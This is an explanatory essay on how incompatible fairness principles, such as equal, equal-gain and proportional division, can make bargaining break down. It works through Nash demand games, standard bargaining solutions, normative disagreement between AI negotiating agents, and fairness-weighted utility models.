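# Incompatible fairness norms as a cause of bargaining breakdown

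## Bargaining, and why costly disagreement needs explaining

Bargaining breaks down when two parties fail to reach any of the agreements that would have left both better off. One proposed cause is that the parties have incompatible fairness norms. A fairness norm here is a rule for dividing gains that a party applies to itself and others, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to contribution. When two parties follow different rules, there may be no division that both will accept. The idea is relevant to strikes, lawsuits, wars and, more recently, AI systems that negotiate for different owners.

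Most of the vocabulary of bargaining comes from economics. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) describes a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals have "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". If there were only one way to collaborate, they would have nothing to argue about. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo 2000) gives the example of a house that its owner, Aruna, would sell for £50,000 or more and that a buyer, Mohan, would buy for £70,000 or less. Any price in between benefits both, but each extra pound Mohan pays goes to Aruna, so they disagree about what the price should be. A bargaining problem is any situation that offers several mutually beneficial agreements over which the parties have opposed preferences.

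### A joint project

A slightly richer example, used from here on, comes from a laboratory experiment that Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) ran with students in Japan and reported in *When Norms are Abandoned*. Two partners put money into a joint project, with A contributing 400 and B contributing 100. The project multiplies the total by four, to 2,000. The partners receive the 2,000 only if they agree on how to divide it. Otherwise, each takes back their own contribution.

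An agreement is a division that both parties accept, giving *x* to A and *y* to B, with *x* + *y* no greater than 2,000. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets without an agreement, which is 400 for A and 100 for B. The surplus is what an agreement yields beyond the sum of the disagreement payoffs, here 2,000 − 400 − 100 = 1,500. In general, with a total *M* and disagreement payoffs *a* and *b*, the surplus is *M* − *a* − *b*, and the parties have something to bargain over whenever it is positive. In the joint project, A gains from any share above 400 and B from any share above 100, so a division of the full 2,000 benefits both if A gets more than 400 and less than 1,900.

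An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither party can be made better off without making the other worse off. A division of 1,200 and 700 is not Pareto-optimal, because either partner could have had another 100 without taking anything from the other. Divisions of 1,200 and 800 and of 1,899 and 101 are both Pareto-optimal, because the test concerns waste and not fairness. Breakdown, which gives the partners 400 and 100, is far from Pareto-optimal because it wastes 1,500.

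Parties can also reach agreement and still waste much of the available value. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents negotiated over packages of several issues and reached agreement 96.2% of the time, yet only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-optimal and the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value on offer. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, and 76.6% of the deals missed it. A package picked at random from those both sides would have accepted would have lost, on average, only 3.7 percentage points more. The agents failed to find available gains. That cannot happen in the joint project, because the whole gain is one sum of money that both parties can see, and they only have to settle how to divide it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called dividing a gain the "distributional" side of bargaining, and illustrated it with two dynamite trucks that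 meet on a road wide enough for one.

We also assume complete information, meaning that A and B both know the options, the payoffs and the disagreement payoffs of both, and each knows that the other knows them. Nash assumed this too, and also that the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining. Real negotiators seldom have complete information, but assuming it rules out misunderstanding and bluffing about these facts, so any remaining disagreement must have another cause.

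### The Nash demand game

Nash first set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and worked out which agreement meets them. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) added a different approach, modelling the negotiation itself as a game in which each party chooses its own moves. The simplest such model is the Nash demand game, introduced in the same paper. For the joint project, it runs as follows.

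1. A and B each name a demand, *x* and *y*, at the same moment and without seeing the other's.
2. If the demands fit within the total, so that *x* + *y* ≤ 2,000, each partner receives exactly what he or she asked for. Nobody gets any remainder.
3. If the demands exceed the total, each partner receives only the disagreement payoff, 400 for A and 100 for B.

Suppose A asks for 1,300 and B asks for 700. If A asked for even one unit more, the demands would be incompatible and A would get only 400, a loss of 900. If A asked for less, A would get less. B is in the same position and would lose 600 by asking for more. Game theorists call this pair of demands an equilibrium because neither person can do better by changing only their own demand.

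The same argument works for other pairs of demands, such as 500 and 1,500 or 1,800 and 200. Any pair that adds up to exactly 2,000 and gives each partner more than the disagreement payoff is an equilibrium, and if the partners deal in whole units there are 1,499 such pairs. All are Pareto-optimal, and A and B rank them in opposite order. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem by this structure, as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences.

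So self-interest and full information do not single out a division. If A is sure that B will ask for 700, A should ask for 1,300, and if A is sure that B will ask for 1,500, A should ask for 500. A's best demand depends on what A expects B to demand, and B's depends on what B expects of A. Schelling saw that more information does not stop this regress. He wrote that "there is no resting place" even when both parties know the limits of the range, because at any outcome inside it at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows this.

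Breakdown can also be an equilibrium. According to Pham and colleagues, this happens when A asks for more than *M* − *b*, here 1,900, and B asks for more than *M* − *a*, here 1,600. If A asks for 1,950 and B for 1,700, A could reach a deal alone only by coming down to 300, and B only by coming down to 50. Both would do better with breakdown, which gives A 400 and B 100. If A asks for 1,500 and B for 900, the deal also fails, but A would have done far better by asking for 1,100, and B by asking for 500. Two partners who care only about money can make these smaller demands only if at least one of them has guessed wrongly about the other.

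Theorists can narrow the set of equilibria by adding a criterion for choosing between them. One is risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed for cases where each party is unsure which equilibrium the other has in mind. Suppose A and B are wavering between 1,300–700 and 1,600–400. By asking for 1,600 instead of 1,300, A stands to gain 300 if B asks for 400 and to lose 900 if B asks for 700, so the higher demand is worthwhile only if A is more than 75% sure that B will ask for 400. By asking for 700 instead of 400, B stands to gain 300 if A asks for 1,300 and to lose 300 if A asks for 1,600, so B needs to be only a little more than 50% sure that A will ask for 1,300. Suppose also that each considers every degree of confidence the other might have equally likely. A then puts the chance that B asks for 400 at 50%, which is too low to justify asking for 1,600. B puts the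 chance that A asks for 1,300 at 75%, which is high enough to justify asking for 700. Both therefore choose 1,300–700.

Kamijo (2023), in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*, proved that the division with the larger product of the two parties' gains over disagreement always wins such a comparison. Here the products are 900 × 600 = 540,000 and 1,200 × 300 = 360,000, so the first division wins. Across all divisions, the criterion picks an equal split of the surplus, as long as both partners value money in proportion to its amount. The result depends on both partners reasoning about each other's doubts in this way, which neither self-interest nor knowledge of the payoffs requires.

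A fixed bargaining procedure can also lead to a single predicted agreement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 result that, under complete information, a natural bargaining game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which one side's first offer is accepted immediately. Muthoo explains such results by noting that offers and counter-offers take time, which both parties value, so the less patient one gives way. If Aruna and Mohan are equally impatient, they will probably settle near £60,000, but if Mohan is desperate for a house, the price rises towards £69,000. Muthoo expects deadlock if neither party loses anything by waiting, since neither then has any incentive to compromise.

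### The puzzle of inefficient disagreement

If talks between A and B collapse, they get 500 in total when they could have had 2,000. Each of the 1,499 divisions above would have given both of them more. We may not know which division they will choose, but it is much harder to see why they would fail to agree on any, since both know all the divisions and prefer every one to no deal.

Political scientists call this the inefficiency puzzle of war. Powell writes that because fighting destroys resources, there are usually divisions of the larger, pre-war pie that would have given each side more than it has after the fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) set the standard that an explanation has to show what kept the two sides from finding a settlement both would have preferred. Showing that war looked attractive to a government, or that the expected benefits exceeded the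 costs, is not enough, because both sides know beforehand that fighting will cost them something and both would be better off reaching the same result without fighting. By that standard, "A turned down 1,000 because 1,000 was too little" explains very little about the joint project, since it accounts for one rejected offer but not for the partners' failure to agree on any other.

Economists meet the same difficulty in explaining strikes. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes the economist John Kennan on why the field has no commonly accepted theory of them. If a theory predicted when a strike would happen and how it would end, the employer and the union could agree to that ending in advance and avoid the strike. A good theory of breakdown therefore seems to undermine itself, at least when the parties are clever enough to use it. To meet Kennan's objection, an explanation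 has to identify an obstacle that remains even when both parties fully understand it.

Nash's original theory does not explain why bargaining breaks down. Nash thought it reasonable to assume that two rational parties would agree to the solution once there was one. More capable agents may not escape the problem either. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks how rational artificial general intelligences, hypothetical AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, could end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off than some other outcome would have.

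### Material loss and loss by the agents' own standards

"Worse off" in that question can mean having less money, as it has so far, or doing worse by one's own preferences. Fearon noted in passing that the puzzle disappears if states enjoy fighting for its own sake, "as a consumption good", because fighting is then no longer a pure cost. Clifton systematically distinguishes conflict that is costly in an observer's view from conflict that is costly in the view of the agents themselves. Conflict is of the second kind only if there is some outcome that all the agents involved prefer to the one they got.

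A party's reservation share is the smallest share it prefers to no deal. In the joint project, the reservation shares are just above 400 and 100 for partners who care only about money. A partner who also minds being treated unfairly may have a much higher reservation share. The figures in the second and third rows are invented for illustration.

| A's reservation share | B's reservation share | Sum | Is there a deal both prefer to breakdown? | Money lost in a breakdown |
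|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 500 | Yes, with 1,500 to spare | 1,500 |
| 1,100 | 700 | 1,800 | Yes, with 200 to spare | 1,500 |
| 1,400 | 900 | 2,300 | No | 1,500 |

The material loss is the same in every row. In the first two rows, breakdown is also a loss by the partners' own standards, so it still needs explaining, although far fewer deals would have avoided it in the second row. In the third row, the partners lose the money but pass up no deal that both wanted, and in that sense all that remains to be explained is why their reservation shares are so high.

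Clifton describes an extreme version of the third row, an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept any settlement but its preferred one. Two such agents with different preferred settlements behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Clifton thinks agents who lose nothing from conflict are quite unlikely, and treats them as the far end of a spectrum. Milder cases resemble the second row. They shrink the range of deals that the parties prefer to conflict, which increases the danger from every other cause of breakdown.

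Fearon's candidates for those causes are private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. Stastny and colleagues propose another, normative disagreement, in which the parties use different principles to choose among agreements that would benefit them both. The question is whether two agents who have complete information and can sign binding contracts may still fail to reach an agreement because each insists on its own principle and their demands are incompatible.

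## How fairness principles turn into demands that do not fit together

People disagree about fair division partly because several principles are easy to defend. Pham and colleagues offered their students a choice of three principles for the joint project. As before, *M* is the total, and *a* and *b* are the contributions of A and B, which are also their disagreement payoffs.

| Principle | A's share | B's share | A gets | B gets |
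|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | *M*/2 | *M*/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gain | *a* + (*M* − *a* − *b*)/2 | *b* + (*M* − *a* − *b*)/2 | 1,150 | 850 |
| Proportional division | *M* × *a*/(*a* + *b*) | *M* × *b*/(*a* + *b*) | 1,600 | 400 |

Equal division treats the partners as equals, regardless of what each contributed. Pham and colleagues give the example of the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, which allocated three rivers to India and three to Pakistan. But half of the total may be worth less to one party than no deal. If the project multiplied the contributions by only 1.5, the total would be 750 and A's half would be 375, less than the 400 A could take back.

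Equal gain avoids this by first returning the contributions and then halving the surplus. One argument for it is that neither partner can have any of the surplus without the other's consent. But the partners' returns differ widely, with A getting back just under three times the 400 A put in and B getting back eight and a half times the 100 B put in.

Under proportional division, both get back four times what they contributed, much as shareholders receive the same dividend on every share. B may object that A takes 1,200 of the 1,500 surplus even though B could have blocked all of it. Pham and colleagues place the three principles on a political spectrum, with equal division as strict egalitarianism, equal gain as liberal egalitarianism and proportional division as libertarianism.

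### Four rules from bargaining theory

Economists usually state division principles more generally, so that they also apply when there is no sum of money to divide. They write *u* for a party's payoff from an agreement and *d* for its disagreement payoff, and choose the agreement that scores best on some welfare function. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the main rules. Each of the last three columns below shows which rules have a property that many theorists consider desirable.

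| Rule | Agreement it selects | Same result if one party's payoffs are in other units? | Same result if unchosen deals disappear? | Do extra options never hurt anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest *u*<sub>A</sub> + *u*<sub>B</sub> | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Largest value of the smaller gain, *u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub> or *u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub> | No | Yes | Yes |
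| Nash | Largest (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and that fraction is as large as possible | Yes | No | Only in some cases |

The utilitarian rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, picks the deal with the greatest total benefit. The egalitarian rule, which Saglam traces to the philosopher John Rawls, picks the deal that gives the most to whoever gains least. Nash meant his rule to describe what his idealised bargainers would agree on. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule measures each party's gain against the most that party could have gained from any deal the other would accept.

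If payoffs are amounts of money, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all give the equal-gain result in the joint project, 1,150 and 850. The utilitarian rule does not single out a division, because every division of the full 2,000 has the same sum. Rachmilevitch (2012) points out in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that maximising the total is equivalent to Pareto-optimality when the parties can transfer money between them. The rules can give different results when payoffs measure something other than money, or when some divisions are unavailable.

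**Scale invariance** means the result does not depend on the units used to measure either party's payoffs. Suppose each unit of money counts as two points for A and one for B. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still give A 1,150 and B 850, because doubling A's payoffs doubles every product and leaves every fraction unchanged. The egalitarian rule now gives A 900 and B 1,100, so that both gain 1,000 points. The utilitarian rule gives A as much as possible, which is 1,900 if B must get at least as much as in a breakdown.

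Whether this is a fault depends on what the points mean. If A is poor and money does A twice as much good, a rule that ignores this leaves out something important, but if the factor of two is only bookkeeping, it should not change how the money is divided. Rachmilevitch describes these two views of payoffs as a basic division within bargaining theory. Rachmilevitch also gives a moral argument for scale invariance, which is that nobody should be able to take advantage of a partner who happens to have a low willingness to pay.

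**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** means that removing deals the parties would not have chosen leaves the result unchanged. Nash argued that if two people think a deal is fair when they have many options, they should be willing to rule out some of the others without changing their minds. Suppose the bank holding the 2,000 will pay B no more than 1,100. The Nash rule still gives B 850, which is under the limit. But B's largest possible gain has fallen from 1,500 to 1,000 while A's is still 1,500, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives B only two thirds of A's gain, and the division becomes 1,300 for A and 700 for B.

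B can argue that a limit on payments nobody was going to make is irrelevant, while A can argue that the limit worsens B's prospects and should therefore reduce B's claim. Theorists have not settled the matter. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, notes that independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition B relies on, is central to Nash's result and has long attracted criticism.

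**Monotonicity** means, roughly, that better options should not make a party worse off. Suppose two parties get nothing without a deal, and can choose payoffs of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or a lottery among them. The Nash rule selects (75, 75). Now replace the (75, 75) deal with (100, 70). For any given payoff to the first party, the second can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash rule now selects (100, 70), so the second party loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead select a lottery that gives each party about 77 on average.

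In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence with a condition that rules out such losses, kept Nash's other conditions, and proved that only their own rule satisfies the resulting set. The new condition protects a party only when the other party's best possible payoff stays the same. If the bank lifts its limit on B, for example, A's share falls from 1,300 back to 1,150 even though no option has disappeared. Stastny and colleagues say the rule also has a stronger property, that no improvement ever hurts anyone, but Kıbrıs explains that of these four rules only the egalitarian one has it.

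No rule has all of these advantages. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, explains the conflict for rules that waste nothing, treat identical parties identically and do not depend on units. Such a rule can satisfy independence or monotonicity but not both, because Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies independence and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies monotonicity. Two careful people can therefore accept the same proofs and still choose different rules. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), which models two agents planning routes through a network, compares all four rules on the ground that fairness depends on context.

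### Demands that exceed the total

Suppose A and B each choose a principle and, in the Nash demand game, demand the share it gives them. The table shows the sum of their demands for each of the nine combinations of the three principles. This sum must not exceed 2,000.

| | B asks for 1,000 (equal division) | B asks for 850 (equal gain) | B asks for 400 (proportional division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A asks for 1,000 (equal division)** | 2,000 | 1,850 | 1,400 |
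| **A asks for 1,150 (equal gain)** | 2,150 | 2,000 | 1,550 |
| **A asks for 1,600 (proportional division)** | 2,600 | 2,450 | 2,000 |

If A, the large contributor, asks for the proportional share and B asks for half, their demands exceed the total by 600. If they swap principles, so that A asks for half and B for the proportional share, their demands add up to only 1,400. They disagree about fairness just as much, but both get what they asked for. The remaining 600 is wasted because nobody gets it. In a negotiation where they could talk, they would at least discover that there was more to share.

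In a demand game, two different fairness principles clash when each gives its holder more than the other would. Suppose A's principle gives A the amount *p* of a total *M*, and B's principle gives A the amount *q*. A then asks for *p* and B asks for *M* − *q*, so the demands add up to *M* + (*p* − *q*). They exceed the total only if *p* is larger than *q*, which means A's principle gives A more than B's principle does. Since both principles divide the same total, B's principle must then also give B more than A's principle does.

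For proportional against equal division, the excess is *M*(*a* − *b*)/(2(*a* + *b*)). It falls from 600 to 200 if the contributions are 300 and 200 instead of 400 and 100, and to zero if they are equal. But the parties lose the whole surplus in any clash, however small the excess. When A asks for an equal gain and B for an equal division, they are only 150 apart, but they lose the same 1,500 as when they are 600 apart.

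Either side could still save the deal, and be better off than if talks failed, by asking only for what the other's demand leaves. A clash of principles therefore causes a breakdown only if both sides refuse to lower their demands, and that refusal needs a separate explanation.

Two rules that divide money the same way can give different splits once the parties differ in their attitude to risk. Kıbrıs works through a tariff negotiation in which one side values its gains in proportion to their size and the other in proportion to their square root, a standard way to represent aversion to risk. The Nash rule gives the cautious side one third, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it about 38%. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the same figures for dividing a pie.

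With B as the cautious partner, those fractions of the joint project's surplus come to 1,400 for A and 600 for B under the Nash rule, and about 1,327 for A and 673 for B under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If A follows the Nash rule and B the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the deal fails because they ask for about 2,073 in total, about 73 more than the surplus.

Game theorists have also studied bargaining in which the parties name rules instead of amounts. Kıbrıs describes a procedure that Eric van Damme proposed in 1986. If the two rules give conflicting results, the procedure removes every outcome in which a party gets more than its own rule gave it. It then applies both rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeats this as often as necessary. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name the Nash rule.

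This apparent support for the Nash rule depends heavily on the procedure. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's procedure can fail to produce a Pareto-optimal outcome, and proposed a modified one. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* includes another procedure, under which the egalitarian rule is the only one that both parties would name in equilibrium in every game. So parties who disagree about rules would have good reason to disagree about the procedure for choosing among them. The equilibrium results also assume that each party will name whichever rule benefits it most, which someone with a sincere view about fairness may refuse to do.

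### Principles that require different joint actions

In a demand game, generous principles lead to demands that can both be met. In some other games, the parties benefit only if they choose the same action, so even generous principles fail if they lead to different actions. Stastny and colleagues use an example called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

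| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players would rather be together than apart, but the first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky. The utilitarian rule selects Bach because the payoffs there add up to 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky because the worse-off player gets 2 there instead of 1.

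The players may also be able to let a coin toss they can both see decide which concert they attend. If Bach has probability *p*, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2*p* for the first player and 2 − *p* for the second. The product of these payoffs is 4 when either concert is certain and reaches its maximum of 4.5 when *p* is one half, so the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss, which gives the first player 3 and the second 1.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the same toss because it gives each player three quarters of the most they could get.

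Other defensible rules give still other answers. Rachmilevitch discusses an equal-loss rule, under which both parties fall short of their best payoff by the same amount. Here the rule requires a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Bach, which leaves each player two thirds of a point short. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends a version of utilitarianism that first rescales each party's payoffs from 0 at disagreement to 1 at that party's best outcome. On that scale Bach, Stravinsky and the coin toss all total 1.5, so the rule permits any of them.

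Suppose the first player follows the utilitarian rule and goes to Bach, while the second follows the egalitarian rule and goes to Stravinsky. Both get nothing. Each has followed the principle that favours them, as in the clash over the joint project. But if they swap principles, the first goes to Stravinsky to help the worse-off player, the second goes to Bach to maximise the total, and they again get nothing. Mutual generosity does not help because a concert cannot be divided, so neither player can concede by asking for a smaller share.

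A player who follows the coin does only a little better against one who always chooses Bach. They meet half the time and get 2 and 0.5 on average, half of what each would get if they always met at Bach.

Demands can therefore be incompatible in two ways. They can add up to more than there is to divide, which requires each party's principle to favour that party. They can also be for different joint actions, which requires only that the principles recommend different things. For example, two companies may face the second problem if their products are useless unless both adopt the same technical standard. Sometimes one company could pay the other to switch, which would turn the problem back into one of division, but then they would have to agree on a fair payment.

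### Why asymmetry matters

The disagreement in this game depends on its lopsided payoffs. In ordinary Bach or Stravinsky, the players get 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other. Stastny and colleagues call a game symmetric when swapping the two payoffs in any possible pair gives another possible pair. They call a welfare function impartial if swapping the players' labels does not change the score. An impartial function must therefore score the two concerts equally, and a fair coin toss between them gives each player 2.5 on average.

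Stastny and colleagues conclude that all impartial welfare functions recommend the coin toss, provided the players have a shared coin. This is slightly too strong. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer the toss, because the total payoff is 5 at either concert and 5 on average with the coin. Some impartial rules even reject the toss. If we score outcomes by the sum of the squared payoffs, for example, each concert gets 13 and the toss gets only 12.5. The four rules above all accept the toss, because none of them ranks an average of two equally good outcomes below the outcomes themselves. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules require it and the utilitarian rule allows it, so parties who follow any of these can settle on it without giving up their principles.

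Peitler thinks it is a mistake to require the toss. Under the standard axioms of rational choice, the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible results, so it cannot be better than all of them. An arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people therefore cannot rationally prefer a coin toss to both of the direct awards, unless the people care about the procedure. Peitler understands fairness as giving everyone equal consideration, which need not mean equal expected outcomes, and cites the American Arbitration Association's figure that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in more than 94.5% of cases. For bargaining, though, the toss only has to be as good as the direct awards, since a party that is indifferent between the options has no reason to hold out against it.

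The shared coin is essential. Without it, two players with the same principle can still miscoordinate and end up at different concerts, because the principle gives them no reason to choose one concert over the other.

In the joint project, too, the principles conflict only when the partners differ in some respect that one principle takes into account and another does not. If A and B each contribute 250, equal division, equal gain and proportional division all give them 1,000 each.

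That difference may not show up in the payoffs, however. Suppose A still contributes 400 and B 100, but both lose their contributions if they fail to agree. The payoffs are now symmetric, since each gets nothing without a deal and anything up to 2,000 with one. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all recommend 1,000 each, and the utilitarian rule allows it. A can still appeal to proportional division and ask for 1,600, because A put in four times as much. Kıbrıs notes that critics object to standard bargaining theory because it treats two negotiations as identical whenever they have the same possible payoffs, however else they differ. Symmetric payoffs therefore prevent conflict among these four rules, but not among all the principles people use.

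### The definition of normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues say that normative disagreement exists when agents "were independently-trained according to inconsistent welfare functions". They are writing about AI systems, such as two companies' negotiating agents, but their broader description, a difference over principles, applies equally to people. The difference matters only where the principles would lead to different agreements. A utilitarian and an egalitarian dividing money after equal contributions can agree on 1,000 each without noticing that their principles differ.

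Whether A and B have a normative disagreement depends on their principles, not on the result of the bargaining. They have one whether their demands total 1,400 or 2,600, but only the demands totaling 2,600 are incompatible.

It also leaves out demands that have no impartial principle behind them. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game whose two equilibria give payoffs of 15 and 10 or of 1 and 11. The second player may insist on 11, but cannot defend it impartially. Swapping the players' payoffs turns 1 and 11 into 11 and 1, which is worse for both players than 15 and 10, so an impartial function that respects unanimous improvements must favour 15 and 10. The same test cannot decide between payoffs of 4 and 1 and payoffs of 2 and 2. Neither pair is worse for both players than the other, even after a swap, so reasonable principles can disagree about which to favour.

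In the same paper, a norm includes a welfare function, the behaviour that complies with the norm, a test for detecting departures and a way of punishing them. Two parties with different norms may therefore choose different outcomes and may also treat each other's principled behaviour as a violation.

Stastny and colleagues also suggest that normative disagreement comes in degrees, which could be measured, for example, by the difference between the highest utilitarian score and the highest egalitarian score available in a game. This is a poor measure because the scores can differ even when the same outcome satisfies both principles. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky with a shared coin, the highest utilitarian score is 5 and the highest egalitarian score is 2.5, but the same coin toss achieves both. Comparing the outcomes that satisfy each principle is more informative, as with the difference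 of 600 between A's proportional share and an equal one.

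## Why an agent would refuse a deal that beats no deal

Suppose A asks for 1,600 of the joint project's 2,000 because that is the proportional share, and B asks for 1,000 because that is half. The deal fails, so A takes back 400 and B takes back 100. But if A knows that B will ask for 1,000, A can get 600 more by asking for 1,000 too. If B knows that A will ask for 1,600, B can get 300 more by asking for 400. So these demands are not an equilibrium.

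For breakdown to be an equilibrium, A would have to ask for more than 1,900 and B for more than 1,600. None of the three principles justifies such demands, since they give A at most 1,600 and B at most 1,000. No other principle that leaves both partners at least as well off as a breakdown could justify them either, because it could never give A more than 1,900 or B more than 1,600.

Different fairness principles are not enough to prevent a deal between partners who care only about the money at stake and can predict each other's demands. Both partners also have to insist on their own principles, refusing a deal that departs from them even when it is materially better than no deal. There are four main explanations of why an agent might do that.

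| Explanation | What it assumes | What would make the agent accept less |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness is part of what the agent wants | The agent dislikes an unfair deal enough to give up money to avoid it | An offer closer to its fair share |
| The agent follows a fixed rule | Training or instruction determines what the agent refuses, and the agent does not weigh the consequences each time | New training or a new instruction |
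| Refusal is a policy that deters exploitation | The agent wants material gains over many dealings, and others can learn or predict what it accepts | Certainty that nobody will learn from this case |
| The agent expects the other to yield | The agent wants material gains and thinks the other is likely enough to give way | Good evidence that the other will not |

An agent can have several of these reasons at once. A union leader may resent a low offer, have orders from the members to reject it, want to protect the union's position in next year's talks, and expect the employer to give in.

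A refusal alone does not show why the agent refused. Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, and some theorists attribute this to a general preference for fairness that also makes people reward kindness. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* challenges this reading, particularly the assumption that punishing unfairness and rewarding kindness come from the same preference.

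### Fairness as part of what the agent wants

Birkeland and Tungodden (2014), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, worked out the first explanation mathematically. They set the total at 1 and consider a party that receives a share *x* but thinks *s* would be fair. In their main example, the party's utility, or overall satisfaction with the deal, is

*u* = *x* − *β*(*x* − *s*)²

*β* is the weight the party gives to fairness, and a party with a weight of zero cares only about money. Because the formula squares the departure from the fair share, large departures matter far more than small ones. For someone with a weight of 8 who thinks a share of 0.75 would be fair, a share of 0.65 has a utility of 0.65 − 0.08 = 0.57, and a share of 0.40 has a utility of 0.40 − 0.98 = −0.58. Breakdown has a utility of zero in this example, so this person would rather have nothing than 40%.

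The reservation share *r* is the point at which the utility of a deal falls to zero. Solving the equation gives

*r* = (1 + 2*βs* − √(1 + 4*βs*)) / (2*β*)

If the fair share is three quarters, the reservation share is (13 − 5)/16 = 0.50 for a weight of 8 and 0.34 for a weight of 2.

Oddly, the formula also implies that some people refuse offers that are too generous. Someone with a weight of 8 who considers an equal split fair would turn down anything above about 82%. Birkeland and Tungodden acknowledge that setting the utility of breakdown at zero is disputable. Someone who cares deeply about fairness may find a breakdown painful in itself, and would then accept less than the formula implies.

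Their first proposition is that if two parties' fair shares add up to more than the total, however small the excess, no deal is possible once both parties give fairness enough weight. Birkeland (2011) gives a simple proof in the earlier *Fairness motivation in bargaining*. As the weight grows, a party's reservation share rises towards its fair share. Once both weights are large enough, each reservation share is below the fair share by less than half the excess, so the two reservation shares still add up to more than the total.

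The second proposition is that parties whose fair shares add up to exactly the total can always make a deal, whatever their weights, because the division they both consider fair is available and both prefer it to a breakdown. Larger weights rule out more of the other divisions, until only the fair one is left. If both parties have a weight of 8 and agree that the first should get a quarter, for example, they can still settle on anything from 12.5% to 50% for the first. Strong feelings about fairness therefore rule out every deal only if the parties' principles conflict.

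Both results hold for many other utility functions, but they require that a reservation share approach the fair share as the weight on fairness grows, so that someone who cared only about fairness would accept nothing less than the fair share. The model does not fit a person who would always see some value in a compromise, however strong their principles.

*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) gives another version of the idea that refusal reflects what people want. In its model of the ultimatum game, people consider what would happen if others acted as they do, and dislike demanding more from others than they would offer themselves. This dislike would restrain someone who claims a large share only when it is convenient, but not necessarily A, who could sincerely say that the smaller contributor should get 400 whichever partner that was.

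### How strong the feelings have to be

Birkeland and Tungodden give the example of two executives dividing a bonus. The first executive's business produced four times as much as the second's, but the second's product sold for twelve times the price, so the second brought in three quarters of the money. The first thinks prices are a matter of luck and claims four fifths, in proportion to the amount produced. The second claims three quarters, in proportion to the money earned. If both place a weight of 8 on fairness, their reservation shares are 0.54 and 0.50. These add up to 1.04, so no deal is acceptable to both.

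Birkeland and Tungodden say that a weight of 8 is not extreme, and cite estimates of 6.0 and 7.7 for the average person. But if the executives have equal weights, a deal is impossible only when the weight exceeds about 6.6, so a deal is possible at 6.0 but not at 7.7. The table shows how the result changes with the weight, and includes two lower estimates explained below.

| Weight on fairness | First executive's reservation share | Second executive's reservation share | Sum | Is a deal possible? |
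|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.447 | 0.412 | 0.859 | Yes |
| 3.8 | 0.454 | 0.418 | 0.872 | Yes |
| 6.0 | 0.509 | 0.470 | 0.979 | Yes |
| 7.7 | 0.536 | 0.496 | 1.032 | No |
| 8.0 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 1.040 | No |

The estimate of 7.7 appears to be twice as large as it should be. It comes from *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007), in which 96 Norwegian business students invested money and then proposed how to divide the proceeds with a partner. The paper's utility function resembles the one above but divides the fairness term by two. Converting the paper's median weight to Birkeland and Tungodden's scale gives 3.8 if we account for that division and 7.7 if we don't.

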